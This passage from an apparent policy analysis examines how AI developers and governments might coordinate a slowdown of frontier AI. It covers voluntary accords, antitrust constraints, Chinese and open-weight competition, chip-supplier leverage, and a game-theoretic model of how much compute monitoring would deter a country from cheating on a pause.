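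Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, although Stan reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies supply computing power to the leading labs. In 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that both had joined a similar voluntary agreement with the Biden administration. Only four of its seven signatories signed the 2026 accord. One of the others, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft within a year, and xAI was too new to be on the earlier list. An agreement that names its members can therefore become incomplete within a few years even if every member keeps to it.

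The US government also made narrower arrangements in 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary review in which developers submit models 30 days before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The largest developers met officials again in August to discuss the rules. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy. Leaving these labs out may have made the talks easier, but they can hardly follow rules they haven't seen.

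A case from December involved only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data and communications. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

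Two close rivals could therefore agree to keep some findings secret without agreeing to slow down. They would give up much less by restricting a few findings than by stopping a line of research that others might continue. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a similar argument against slowing such research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), saying that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

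### Antitrust law

Antitrust law is a particular problem for small groups of leading companies. In the United States, courts almost automatically rule against agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared method for testing models resembles an ordinary technical standard, but a promise to delay new models looks more like a limit on output.

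Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It is hard to say whether a slowdown would harm customers overall. Companies that used less computing power for research would have more for serving customers, but those customers would wait longer for better models.

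The Trump administration has shown little interest in bringing antitrust cases against AI companies. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said enforcers should be wary of intervening in AI because the market was competitive (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," he said. But his argument depends on those labs competing, so they could not rely much on it if all five agreed to slow down. State attorneys general, customers and smaller rivals can also sue, regardless of the White House's position.

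A law that limited every developer's speed would avoid much of this difficulty, since companies that obeyed it would not be conspiring. It would also bind developers that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. Companies could still lobby for terms that kept newcomers out, so Doctorow's and Horowitz's objection would remain.

Another risk of private talks is that executives who meet to discuss safety could move on to discussing prices. In market experiments, communication helped firms keep prices high. An agreement could reduce the risk by limiting meetings to safety, requiring a record and letting officials attend.

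### Chinese developers and open-weight models

American companies could keep to a shared slowdown only while developers outside it stayed behind. Gan modelled this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the follower catches up. If the leader stopped completely, it would stay ahead for 12 months, twice its original lead.

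Gan took those 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement. In the model, that figure implies that diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, but nobody has measured this share. If Chinese developers relied mostly on their own research, an American pause could last little more than six months before they caught up.

In Gan's model, a pause within those 12 months works almost as well if the leading country pauses alone as if both countries do. The chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent to 29 per cent if it pauses alone, and to 27 per cent if both pause. A longer pause needs both countries. If both stopped for 24 months, the chance would fall to 7 per cent, provided that the danger ended as soon as one country completed its most advanced AI safely. If the other country's programme carried on and remained dangerous, the chance would be 79 per cent, almost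 the same as without a pause.

A joint pause looks unlikely for now. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported President Trump's refusal at the start of October, shortly after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Rendall and colleagues still want the United States to pursue cooperation on AI safety, partly because they fear that American efforts to win could push China into a race it has not yet joined.

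Open-weight models are a problem for any agreement among a few developers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. One developer's release gives every outsider a model to build on, as in the unilateralist's curse, where a single actor can do what all the others chose not to. Members could promise not to publish the weights of their most dangerous models, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that would not be members. Customers could also switch to those models if the American companies stopped improving their own.

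### Agreement among suppliers

Developers need chips, and far fewer companies make them than use them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Five American companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Under the repeated-game condition, an agreement among three suppliers would need a discount factor of only 0.67, compared with 0.89 for an agreement among the nine developers within a year of the frontier.

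That comparison assumes that suppliers would gain as much from restraint as developers, which is doubtful because a chip maker earns more when its customers race. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but none of the four layers concerns who Nvidia sells chips to.

Chip makers could enforce an agreement by stopping deliveries, but developers could still use the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. A cloud company can cut off a customer that is already training a model, although its contract may not allow this. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle could more easily do this fairly than Google or SpaceX, whose own labs compete with the customers they would cut off. A joint refusal to supply a developer could break antitrust law unless a government ordered it.

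The United States already uses this chokepoint by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A domestic version could require suppliers to serve only developers that accept a common limit. It would affect start-ups that rent all their chips more than companies that already own theirs.

### What verification would require

Verifying that developers are keeping to a limit means accounting for their computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that each party declare its large-scale AI computing and show that all of it went to permitted uses. Tracking electricity, data or algorithms instead would be more intrusive, because electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that inspectors would have to search almost everywhere.

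Tools for enforcing an agreement include chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes how an agreement could set a threshold for computing power and check everything above it. It considers only whether such checks are technically feasible, not commercial, legal or sovereignty objections. The threshold would have to be low to catch every dangerous project, because about 10,000 H100-equivalents could train a model above California's training-compute threshold in six months. A lower threshold would mean more sites to inspect, however many companies there were.

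*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes from the nuclear record that the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could become manageable with enough preparation. Inspectors would need affordable ways to check what chips were doing without learning a company's secrets. Baker also recommends starting with an incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will.

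Even a good inspection system may become inadequate during a long pause. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" has the United States and China stop frontier development for five years, with inspectors counting chips and training allowed only in audited data centres. Gan tested whether two countries would keep to such an agreement. Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the later a country started cheating, the less time monitors would have to detect it before it reached the frozen frontier.

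The calculation compares four payoffs. On Gan's invented scale, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without getting caught 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. A country that gets caught in time ends up in an open race. The monitoring needed to deter it is:

findings per month = ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ÷ w = 0.383 ÷ w

where w is the number of months a cheat would need to catch up. "Findings per month" is the rate at which monitors would detect a continuing violation, so its inverse is the average time they would take. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and on Gan's assumed costs each country would pay for monitors that take an average of 18 months to find cheating, but no faster.

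| Months since the pause began | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Average detection time needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 18 months |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 months |

The agreement could last until month 18.9, after which deterrence would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this limit to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, the limit would be month 25.5. Even the longest of these limits is well short of Plan A's five years.

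The required detection times are long because monitors can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. At the start, they need only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. Governments might reasonably want better odds, but to get a 90 per cent chance, each country would have to give up about three and a half times what it gains from cooperating.

The dates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. They also depend on the assumption that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat.

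The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the two sides' relative strength. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The catch-up time shrinks only while computing power keeps growing, so if chip makers stopped deliveries to both countries during the pause, monitors would not have to work faster every month. They would, however, also have to watch for smuggled chips.
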